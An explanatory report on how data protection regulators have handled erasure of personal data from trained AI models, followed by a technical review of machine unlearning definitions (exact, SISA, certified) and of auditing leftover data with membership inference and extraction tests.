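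The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The settlement, announced in December 2023, banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. A federal court entered it on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *Decision*.

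The FTC required Rite Aid to destroy the photos and videos and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition*. HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to destroy the photos and videos, and 60 days to identify every outside company that had received them and tell those companies to delete them.

The Rite Aid order's duty to contact outside companies goes further than the Everalbum order, which has no clause on copies held by customers or suppliers. Two contractors had helped Rite Aid build its database of suspects, so deleting only the chain's own copies might have achieved little. But telling a supplier to delete data does not prove that the supplier did so. Rite Aid was also poorly suited to this task, since the FTC's complaint accused it of assessing many suppliers' security orally, without keeping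 supporting documents.

The order had independent assessors examine only Rite Aid's information security programme. For the order's other requirements, the FTC's announcement mentions only a yearly certification from the chief executive. Rite Aid has since closed all its stores after a second bankruptcy, and it is hard to see who would now ask the suppliers again.

The FTC included similar deletion terms in its cases against the doorbell camera company Ring in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024. Its 2023 case against Amazon was closer to an ordinary erasure request. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa voice recordings and undermined parents' requests to delete them. The settlement barred Amazon from using recordings covered by a deletion request to create or improve its products, which prevented further training on them but did not reverse training that had already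 happened.

### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC's order did not require Everalbum to hire anyone to confirm the destruction. It allowed, but did not require, the FTC to check by demanding further sworn reports and records within ten days, interviewing employees who agreed to talk, and sending investigators posing as customers. After a year, Everalbum had to explain in detail whether and how it had complied, and it had to keep all the records needed to show its compliance. The order lasts for at least 20 years.

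A sworn statement is better evidence than an email from customer services because lying in it is a crime, but it does little about honest mistakes. A face recognition model with 25 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes. A million photos of two megabytes each take up two terabytes, 20,000 times as much. The photos are hard to overlook, but an engineer could easily leave a copy of the model on an old laptop without the knowledge of the executive who signs the statement.

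An inspector could hash each model file before it is destroyed, then search the company's storage for files with the same hash. This would find exact copies but miss any that somebody had trained further, since changing a single parameter changes the hash.

The inspector might do better by posing as a customer. Suppose the old model wrongly matched 40 out of 1,000 difficult pairs of strangers, and the company's new model repeats 38 of those mistakes. Two models trained on different photos would probably not agree so closely, so the inspector would have good reason to ask where the new one came from. But someone has to record the old model's answers before the company destroys it, which the Everalbum order did not require.

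### Reaching a company abroad

In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to run short of money. Alipay calculated the scores for Apple, which used them when grouping several small purchases into one charge. The data came from the Korean payment app Kakao Pay, which had given Alipay information about roughly 40 million users without their consent, including people who had never used the app to pay Apple. The authority fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won and Apple about 2.4 billion won.

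As with Everalbum, the order covered the model as well as the data. Apple could serve as an outside check because it would notice if the scores stopped arriving, but it could not tell whether Alipay had kept a copy of the model.

Authorities have had much more trouble getting Clearview AI to comply. The American company has collected billions of photos of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers and stores it as a separate record, so deleting one person's data is technically routine. In January 2021, Hamburg's authority told Clearview to delete the numbers for one man, Matthias Marx. The same authority later decided that language models hold no personal data, which is compatible with its earlier position because Marx's numbers described only his face.

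France's CNIL went further in October 2022, when it fined Clearview €20 million and gave it two months to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. The penalty for each day of delay after that was €100,000. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied. As in the Danske Bank case, that was enough for the regulator to act, and in 2023 the CNIL demanded another €5.2 million.

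Clearview maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU, but Italy, Greece and the Netherlands all fined it. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In Britain, the ICO told Clearview in 2022 to delete UK residents' data, but whether the ICO had jurisdiction was still in dispute in 2025.

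The contrast with Alipay may be due more to leverage than to technology. The Korean authority was also dealing with Kakao Pay and Apple, which both had businesses in the country to protect. A better test of Clearview's database would not have helped the CNIL, because Clearview would not have let anyone run it.

### Cases that left the model in place

X, formerly Twitter, used its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the High Court in Dublin to stop this use. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent in September, and the court proceedings ended.

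The DPC's announcements concerned the use of the posts for training and did not mention removing anything from Grok's parameters. xAI released a new version, Grok-2, five days after X first gave the undertaking, and a user who had posted in June could not tell from the announcements whether Grok-2 had been trained on the post. The DPC could have asked a court to enforce the undertaking if X had broken it, but nobody outside X could see whether it had. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether the training had been lawful.

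Italy's authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. To lift the block, it required OpenAI, among other things, to let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced an erasure procedure and said it could not yet correct the errors. It presumably could not remove a fact from the model either, so "erasure" most likely meant stopping ChatGPT from showing the information. The Garante let the service resume at the end of April.

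In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and told the company to run a six-month public information campaign, but did not order it to destroy a model. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. For people whose data OpenAI had used in training, the main practical results of the three-year case were better notices and a form for objecting.

The largest settlement of this kind came from a copyright case, *Bartz v Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading more than seven million pirated books. According to Kawrani and Joshi, two Indian law students, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies infringed copyright. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the files from two pirate libraries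 within 30 days of a final ruling, but the remedy did not extend to its models.

Destroying the files fits the ruling, because the judge found the library of pirated books unlawful. It would be a poor precedent for erasing personal data, because it doesn't remove what a model has memorised. It can also make later checks harder, since an auditor needs the exact text to measure memorisation. Copies of a published book are easy to find, but there may be no other copy of Hanneke's forum post once the developer deletes its own.

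Kawrani and Joshi argue that a company ordered to erase data from AI has only two options. It can retrain, which amounts to destroying the model and building another, or it can delete the source files, which is only symbolic compliance. They conclude that regulators should concentrate instead on lawful sourcing, traceable data and audits. The cases mostly support their account of the two options, with Everalbum an example of destroying the model and *Bartz* of deleting the files.

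The conclusion is less convincing for small models. Everalbum could train a new face recognition system on photos it was allowed to use, and a company of its size might be able to afford that. Rite Aid and Alipay also used specialised systems. The dilemma is much harder for a language model with hundreds of millions of users. The EDPB accepts that authorities may order the erasure of a whole model, but it is hard to imagine an authority doing so because the training data included a post about someone's slipped disc.

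### Ten developers make changes for the ICO

Developers told the ICO in 2024 that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical and that they preferred output filters, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. The regulator has since tried to negotiate improvements. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise 11 developers, chosen for their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

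On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven companies had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to doing so. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

The changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would document in more detail why it uses personal data in training, its safety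 measures and the filters that exclude some data.

Both examples improve what a company writes about its training but leave the trained models unchanged. Anyone can read Anthropic's policy to check that the company has updated it, but checking that Apple's filters work as described requires access to Apple's systems. The ICO says it is monitoring the developers' progress.

Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the UK regulator, the ICO, accepts that nobody has settled how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. This suggests that the ICO expects the law, the technology or both to change before developers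 can fully comply.

The ICO is nevertheless concerned that people can increasingly extract training data from models, possibly including email signatures and passwords, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. It expects developers to show they have safeguards that "materially reduce risk".

A developer could meet that expectation and still leave many people exposed. If someone could extract personal data about 100,000 people from a model, a safeguard that stopped 90% of this extraction would reduce the risk materially but still leave 10,000 people's data extractable. An auditor would need to know how much data someone could extract before the safeguard and how the developer measured the improvement.

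### Ireland intervenes before training

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) also does much of its work with AI companies outside formal investigations. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes its supervision between 2021 and 2025 as voluntary and based on engagement. The DPC tries to influence products before companies start processing personal data, and to identify serious risks before products launch in Europe.

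Intervening before training avoids the need to erase posts from a model later, but it can't help people whose data a developer has already used. A voluntary system also depends on companies describing their plans accurately, although the DPC can still use its formal powers if talks fail.

Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents reached through users' accounts. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) told them that this would breach the GDPR and got them to commit not to do it, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026).

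The plan would have affected people who had never used an agent. Suppose Hanneke emails a friend about her slipped disc, and the friend connects an AI agent to his inbox. The agent's developer could have trained a model on her message without her knowing the agent existed, so she would have had no reason to object or to ask for erasure afterwards.

The companies had nothing to remove from a model, because their commitments concern training that the DPC says "will not now happen". The DPC's statement gives no deadline and describes no proof of compliance, beyond saying that the DPC will work to ensure the companies keep their commitments and will take further action where necessary. It also doesn't name the companies, so a user cannot tell which agents the commitments cover.

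The DPC should find these promises easier to check than an erasure. It could ask each company for a list of the data sources behind every new model, then inspect the software that feeds data into training to see whether it draws on private messages. That wouldn't prove that no private message had entered the training data, since a user might paste a private email into a public forum. But the inspectors would be examining files and connections between systems, which they can read, instead of trying to interpret a model's parameters.

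Health data and other specially protected information are still under discussion. The DPC has secured commitments from several companies not to train on such data, and insists that anyone who does must fully comply with the GDPR. That may be difficult, because, as Jameson observes, none of the GDPR's conditions for using this kind of data applies neatly to developing a model.

The DPC also reminds people that they can opt out of having their data used for training, though this only helps with future models.

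## What would it mean for a model to have forgotten someone?

Before an authority can order a developer to remove Hanneke Vos's forum post from a trained model, it has to know what counts as removal. Researchers who study unlearning consider the post forgotten if the model is like one that the developer trained without it. Their definitions differ in how close the match has to be, but all of them begin with a list of training texts, whereas data protection law begins with a person.

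### Retraining as the reference point

The strictest definition is exact unlearning. The developer could train a model on everything and then unlearn Hanneke's post, or it could leave the post out from the start. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) considers the unlearning successful if both procedures produce the same distribution of models.

They compare distributions because training is partly random, so a developer that trains twice on the same files gets two different models. An auditor therefore has no single "model without Hanneke" to compare with the developer's model, parameter by parameter. Exact unlearning requires only that any given model be as likely to result from unlearning her data as from retraining without it.

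Retraining from scratch without the post meets this definition, because a text that no training step used cannot have changed any parameter. The developer also doesn't have to work out how the post affected the old model, which nobody can do reliably for a large neural network.

In January 2025 the EDPB published an expert report, Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, that favours retraining on legal grounds too. Shrishak concludes that deleting the model and retraining without the person's data implements the right to erasure effectively. The EDPB commissioned the report but has not adopted its views. Shrishak adds that retraining works well for small models but is expensive for large ones, and that it requires the developer to still have the training data. A developer that has deleted that data to protect privacy cannot carry out exact unlearning.

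Shrishak also describes a compromise in which the developer trains with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The developer deletes each person's stored data on request but retrains only once enough requests have built up. Until then, the model still contains a small contribution from each deleted record. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this contribution can't be zero, because a model that no record affected would learn nothing.

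### Splitting the training data

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to achieve exact unlearning with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. The system answers a question by combining the sub-models' answers, for example by majority vote. If Hanneke's post is in shard 7, the developer retrains only sub-model 7, because the others were not trained on it.

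Slicing shortens retraining further. The developer feeds each shard to its sub-model in slices and saves a copy of the parameters before each new slice. If the post is in slice 30, training can resume from the copy saved just before that slice. The developer must also delete the copies it saved after training on slice 30, which carry the post's influence as an old backup would.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On a dataset of house-number photos, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Each sub-model was trained on only a twentieth of the data, which reduces accuracy more on harder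 tasks.

The speed-up shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight randomly placed records fall in about seven of 20 shards on average, but 60 records fall in about 19, so the developer has to retrain almost everything. The speed-up also shrinks if one person's data is scattered. If a dozen other websites copied Hanneke's post and the developer kept every copy, her one request would affect nearly ten of the 20 shards.

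Bourtoule and colleagues cut the accuracy loss on difficult tasks to about two points by starting from a model already trained on other data. The unlearning is exact only if that starting model was never trained on the data to be removed. Shrishak warns that deletions can reduce accuracy more for small groups in the data, and recommends checking a model's accuracy for each group after unlearning.

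SISA doesn't depend on a particular kind of model, so in principle a developer could use it for a language model. The developer would then have to run 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, for every word of an answer. It would also have to choose SISA before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that an existing model such as Llama 3 405B can't be converted to this design.

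Some newer language models do use a form of split training. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model made of "experts", groups of parameters that different data owners train separately on their own closed datasets. The operator can exclude an expert, and the data behind it, without further training. This would suit a publisher that wants to withdraw its archive, but not Hanneke, whose post came from the open web and would be among the public data used to train the general expert.

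*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) covers fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Its method could help the online shop if it had fine-tuned its chatbot on customers' messages, but it would not affect the developer's original training.

### Adjusting the model instead

Approximate unlearning means adjusting the existing parameters to imitate retraining. The simplest method is to run the training step backwards. Training on Hanneke's post added η∇log p(θ) to the parameters, which made her words more likely, so the developer subtracts a similar amount to make them less likely.

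That does not restore the earlier model, because every later training step started from parameters that her post had already shifted. The developer also has to know when to stop. If the developer goes too far, the model will give her words a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would, and that gap is a trace of the post.

Developers have a reason to try making a trained model forget, because it can take far less computing than training did. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) cites an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model that had taken 184,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to train. The experimenters tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books in about one hour. But methods like this come with no proof that they work, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) found much stronger traces of the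 supposedly forgotten data after several of them than after methods that have such a proof.

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with such a proof. The "certificate" is a theorem about the method, not a document from a regulator. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea as a guarantee that nobody can distinguish the model from one that was never trained on the data. Its definition allows a small difference, limited by two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta).

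Let U be the model after unlearning, and R a reference model that the developer could have made without the forget set, the texts to be removed. For every set S of possible models, the method must satisfy both of these conditions:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

We can treat S as the set of models that some test would flag for leftover data. The first condition then limits how much more often the test can flag an unlearned model than a reference model. Because the conditions hold for every S, they hold for every test, including tests that read all the parameters and tests that nobody has invented yet. The EDPB warned that withstanding a known attack is evidence of resistance only to that attack. A valid proof with small ε and δ doesn't have this limitation.

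If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. A small δ allows rare failures. For example, a developer that retrained properly for 99,999 requests in 100,000 and did nothing for the remaining one would satisfy the conditions with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

An auditor should also ask what R is. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that some procedure could have produced R without using the forget set. In the paper's method, R is a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy treatment as U. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that U will be as accurate as an ordinary retrained model.

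### How much difference ε allows

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy et al., 2025) presents the definition as a contest between a tester and the unlearning method, which makes ε easier to interpret. Suppose δ is zero and a regulator's test wrongly flags 5% of reference models, which is its false positive rate. The test's power is the share of unlearned models that it flags.

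The first condition limits the test's power to e^ε × 0.05. The second condition gives another limit when S is the set of models that pass the test. Since 95% of reference models pass, at least e^(−ε) × 0.95 of the unlearned models must pass too, so the power is at most 1 − e^(−ε) × 0.95. No test can have more power than the smaller of the two limits.

| ε | Reference models flagged, per 1,000 | Unlearned models flagged by the best possible test, per 1,000 |
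|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | at most 55 |
| 1 | 50 | at most 136 |
| 3 | 50 | at most 953 |

At ε = 0.1, the power is at most about 5.5%, so no test would do noticeably better than flagging models at random. A regulator could therefore treat the model as if the developer had retrained it without the person's data. Testing the model for traces of that data would be pointless, and the regulator would do better to check that the proof applies and that the developer followed the method.

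At ε = 1, the limit is 13.6%. A flag on one model would still be weak evidence against its developer. But a regulator that tested 1,000 models could see 136 flags, when it would expect 50 if none of the models carried traces. It would rightly conclude that some did, without knowing which.

At ε = 3, the limit is about 95%, so the proof allows for traces that a good test would nearly always find. The actual traces may be much fainter, since ε sets a maximum, but the developer has not proved that they are. It could still truthfully describe its method as "certified", so a regulator learns very little from that word without also knowing ε.

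The same numbers limit what an observer can learn about Hanneke. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model once trained on her post. With δ = 0, examining the model can raise that to at most 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3.

No theorem determines which of these is enough to satisfy Article 17. Koloskova and colleagues chose ε = 1 for their main experiments, but no authority has adopted it as a legal threshold.

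### Which models have a proof

Most proofs depend on the shape of the loss function, the measure of the model's errors that training reduces. For simple models, such as a linear formula that predicts whether a customer will return a purchase, the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point in the cases the proofs usually cover. Removing a record shifts that point slightly. The developer can estimate the shift from the bowl's slope and curvature, move the parameters to the estimated point, and add noise to hide the remaining error. Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for models of this kind.

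Even there, some proofs fail when a model has about as many parameters as training records. Pandey and colleagues show that the usual assumptions about the bowl can't all hold in that case, even for a basic form of linear regression. They prove a new guarantee that holds only if the number of deletions grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records, which is about 32 for a million records.

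A neural network's loss has many valleys, and removing one record could send training into a different one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues list only four lines of work with certified guarantees for such losses. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the three earlier ones assume that the loss is smooth, which rules out many modern networks.

Koloskova and colleagues use noise to avoid assumptions about the loss. Their main method first shrinks the parameters, if necessary, to keep their overall size under a cap. It then trains the model further on only the retained data, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to it. Each noisy step further obscures the forget set's remaining influence on the model. Once there is enough noise to meet the chosen ε and δ, ordinary training restores the lost accuracy. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the first 30 steps, but after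 about one more pass through the data it overtook that of a model retrained from scratch.

They tested this on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, removing a random tenth of the training data. The method needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on a standard set of small photos, while retraining needed 18. Reaching 50% accuracy took 23 passes with the method and 30 with retraining. A developer that wants its model to be as good as before therefore saves less than the best reported figures.

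A language model with 70 billion parameters has 3.5 million times as many parameters as the larger test network. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is harder to use on very large models. The simplest version, which adds all the noise at once, shows why. It adds noise of the same strength to every parameter, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Going from 20,000 parameters to 70 billion would make the noise about 1,900 times larger relative to the cap on the model's size.

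Researchers can save some computation by unlearning only the last layers of a model. Koloskova and colleagues did this with an image-recognition network whose earlier layers had been trained on a public dataset. They kept those layers fixed and could still certify unlearning for the whole model, because the fixed layers had never been trained on the data to be forgotten. The savings were modest, with 32 passes instead of 34 needed to reach 60% accuracy on the harder of two tasks.

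*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar division to a model with three billion parameters. It addresses a different weakness in the proofs, which assume exact arithmetic even though computers round numbers. As a service processes successive deletions, rounding errors can build up until its stored figures no longer match the data it has kept. A check against those figures can then approve a model that is too far from a retrained one. Zhao and colleagues calculate a guaranteed upper limit on how far the parameters about to be released are from those that retraining would give, and withhold the model unless they can show that the distance is small enough.

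Their guarantee covers a simple final layer, and the rest of the three-billion-parameter model stays unchanged. This could work well for a company that trains a final layer on its own customers' records. It doesn't help Hanneke, because a developer that scraped her post from the web used it to train the part that stays unchanged.

*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), which covers models that several parties train together without a central server, still relies on convex losses. *SoK*, a survey from May 2026, treats certification for non-convex models as a barrier to its practical use on large models. None of these methods certifies the removal of a post from all the parameters of a large language model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the definition of unlearning among the field's unsolved problems.

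### Facts that survive retraining

Suppose the developer ignores the cost and retrains its language model without Hanneke's post. The unlearning is exact, with ε and δ both zero. A user then asks the chatbot about Hanneke Vos from Deventer, and it answers that she has a slipped disc.

The model could have learned about Hanneke's back from someone else. Perhaps a friend wrote in a rowing club's newsletter that it would keep her out for the season. In that case, the model could still reveal the fact after the developer had completely removed her own post. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) notes that language models can even reproduce a memorised passage after the developer has removed its source document, because other documents contain overlapping text.

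The model could also have inferred the information from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data but with data from many similar people. When a user supplies public details about the person, such as an address and demographic information, the model combines them with what it learned from the others to reveal something about the person's health. They also describe an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures that could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's holiday photos from Disney parks.

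The law treats these two cases differently. The newsletter contains Hanneke's personal data, no matter who wrote it, so her right to erasure can cover it unless an exception such as freedom of expression applies. An inference from other people's records is harder to classify. Under the EDPB's draft anonymisation test, it would count as a product of general patterns, because someone could draw the same conclusion from a model trained without her data. But Bogen and colleagues report that California's regulators treat inferences about a person as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

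In another respect, exact unlearning removes more than Hanneke asks for. It also removes the tiny amount about Dutch grammar and rowing machines that the model learned from her post, though she presumably doesn't mind if the model keeps the grammar.

### Deciding which documents are hers

Every definition of unlearning assumes that someone has already compiled the forget set, the list of texts to remove. A proof that the developer has removed those texts is therefore only as useful as the list.

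Bogen and colleagues observe that deletion laws tend to assume clear boundaries, such as all the data in one customer's account, whereas training datasets are rarely organised by person. They ask whether a developer asked to remove someone's images should delete only the pictures that show that person alone, or also family photos, or also pictures where the person is in the background. Even if everyone agreed on the rule, the software that searches for the images would make mistakes.

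Hanneke's list has the same problem. It should include her post, the copies on other sites and probably the replies that quote her, although deleting those replies also removes other people's words. A search for her full name would miss the newsletter if it calls her "Hanneke V.", and would also find posts about other women called Hanneke Vos. The developer can leave facts about her in the model by listing too little, or remove material that nobody asked it to remove by listing too much.

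Pandey and Kulkarni try to remove a whole category of data, such as toxic language, without a complete list of examples. They treat the category as a probability distribution and look for a small set of examples whose removal makes the remaining data clearly different from the unwanted category but still close to the data worth keeping. This approach might eventually work for a public figure who appears in thousands of documents. So far, their results concern idealised statistical distributions, which differ greatly from web pages about a person.

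Building on Bogen and colleagues, Hutson and colleagues argue that a model can match a retrained one statistically and still defeat the purpose of privacy law, which is to give people control over how others see them. They call what remains "latent traces", which is misleading if the unlearning was exact, because whatever remains must then have come from other data. Their broader point still holds, since a person whose diagnosis appears in a chatbot's answer gains little from knowing that the model learned it from other data. They recommend unlearning as a partial remedy, alongside outside oversight and limits on data collection, with stronger measures for more serious violations.

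Whether removal is enough may depend on why the person asked for it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that retraining could resolve a complaint about using someone's data without consent, even if the model can still infer things about them from data that others agreed to share. If Hanneke objects mainly to strangers learning about her back, the developer could retrain perfectly and still have to stop the chatbot from telling them.

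## Can an auditor detect leftover data by testing the model?

No one can yet prove that a single post has been removed from all the parameters of a large language model, so an auditor has to test for leftovers. The auditor can check whether the model gives the post a suspiciously high probability, try to make the model reproduce it, or compare the model with an earlier version. Such tests have shown that several unlearning methods don't work, but they are much worse at confirming that a method has worked, and they miss most traces in large language models.

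### Scoring Hanneke's post

A membership inference test estimates whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to distinguish a model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on new data. They tested it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence alone reveals something about them.

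The tester first scores the item. For Hanneke Vos's forum post, the score could be the average log probability the model assigns to each token. Training on the post raises the score. But a short, ordinary post scores high in any model, and one full of rare words scores low, so the score alone is weak evidence of whether the model was trained on the post.

The second step is to work out what score to expect. In the likelihood-ratio test from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), the tester trains many similar models, some with the post and some without, and records the post's score in each. In a made-up example, the scores average −2.8 in models trained with the post and −3.0 in models trained without it, and each group forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer's model scores −2.7, that result is about 2.7 times as likely under the first curve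 as under the second, which is weak evidence that the model was trained on the post.

Finally, the tester sets a threshold above which the result counts as a detection. A threshold of −2.67 would wrongly flag 5% of the models trained without the post and correctly flag 26% of those trained with it. Lowering the threshold to −2.9 would correctly flag 69% but wrongly flag 31%. No threshold detects most of the models trained with the post while wrongly flagging few of the others, because the curves overlap too much.

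In an erasure audit, the developer usually admits that it trained on the post and says it has since removed it. The tester therefore needs a different first curve, drawn from models that trained on the post and then had the developer's unlearning method applied to them. The tester should compare their scores with those of models that never trained on the post.

All this training takes a lot of computing time. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) reports that the test usually uses 512 comparison models and takes about 4.8 hours on a graphics chip for each photo tested, using small image classifiers. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified only 9.7% of training images in one standard photo collection and 25.4% in another. The paper's faster method trains two models instead of 512 and scores flipped, rotated and shifted copies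 of the photo, which cuts the time by 88.3%. Even two training runs would be far too many for one request about a large language model.

### Making the model repeat the post

In an extraction test, the tester enters the beginning of Hanneke's post and checks whether the model continues with the rest. Cooper and colleagues did this with books. The tester can use a chat window, but access to the model's probabilities gives a more reliable answer. Either way, the tester needs the exact wording of the post.

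A long, unusual passage that the model reproduces word for word is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the model may still contain the passage even if a test doesn't produce it, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that had learned to produce a secret after a particular trigger phrase. The experimenters applied a standard unlearning method until a checker of the kind used in practice no longer detected the secret. The model still produced it every time they used the trigger phrase.

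The experimenters had included the documents containing the trigger in the data to keep, so the unlearning method preserved the link between the trigger and the secret, as asked. Something similar could happen if the developer removes Hanneke's post but keeps a reply that quotes it. An auditor who prompts the model with the opening of her post might not recover her question, even though a prompt based on the reply could.

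Testers should also try slightly altered versions of the item. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) found that an unlearned model may still recognise a forgotten item after small changes to it, even when a retrained model does not.

An auditor needs to run both the membership test and the extraction test, because a model that passes one may still fail the other. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it.

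### How well the tests work on language models

Researchers usually summarise a membership test by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether earlier tests had done badly on language models because they used little computation or because the task is hard. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and one billion parameters, and ran the full likelihood-ratio test with 128 comparison models. The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, and was 0.553 for the largest model.

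The test worked better when the model had trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. A post that a dozen other sites copied should therefore be easier to detect than one that appeared once.

Studies using other models and data found similar results. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) covers several stages of training and carefully matches training texts to texts not used in training. The best test reached an AUC of 0.68, although curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than other text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) took models partway through training and compared texts already used with texts from the same collection that would be used later. Current tests had limited success. On the smallest model, one test caught 2.5 times as many training texts as guessing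 would at a false positive rate of 1%, but this advantage shrank on larger models.

A test with an AUC of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 1% would detect only about 5% of real traces, assuming the scores form two bell curves of equal width. Suppose an authority runs it on the posts of 10,000 people, and that the posts of 100 of them have left a trace in the model. The test would flag about five of those 100 people and wrongly flag 99 others, so roughly 95% of its flags would be false. Most of these studies also tested for the full effect of training. An unlearning method that removes part of that effect leaves a smaller trace to detect.

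Hanneke's post may be one of the easier cases. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that tests worked better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, when comparable unseen posts were available. The evidence was much weaker for long documents. In other cases the tests found a signal, but any useful threshold produced too many errors to support an accusation about an individual text.

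Even the likelihood-ratio test looks less reliable under realistic conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that far more of the test's detections were wrong when developers had trained their models to generalise well and when only a small share of the tested records had been in the training data. The records the test flagged most confidently also varied from run to run. Its scores still ranked the records usefully, so an authority could use them to decide which records to examine first.

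### Can a high score prove anything?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection, which would apply even to a much better test. To accuse a developer based on a high score, a tester has to know how often a model trained without the post would produce such a score. Finding out means retraining the model many times without the post. Outsiders don't know a commercial model's training data or exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training if they did.

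The simplest substitute testers have tried is to compare Hanneke's post with posts written after the model's training ended, which it can't have seen. But newer posts mention newer products and events, so the model may give them lower scores for that reason alone. Hayes and colleagues attribute some of the impressive results in earlier studies, with AUCs of around 0.8, to this mistake. *CheckMIABench* takes the useful precaution of checking whether software that doesn't use the model can tell the two groups of texts apart.

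An auditor can make the groups more alike by choosing posts from just before and just after the cutoff, but this helps only people who posted around that time. The official cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have copied the forum a year before it.

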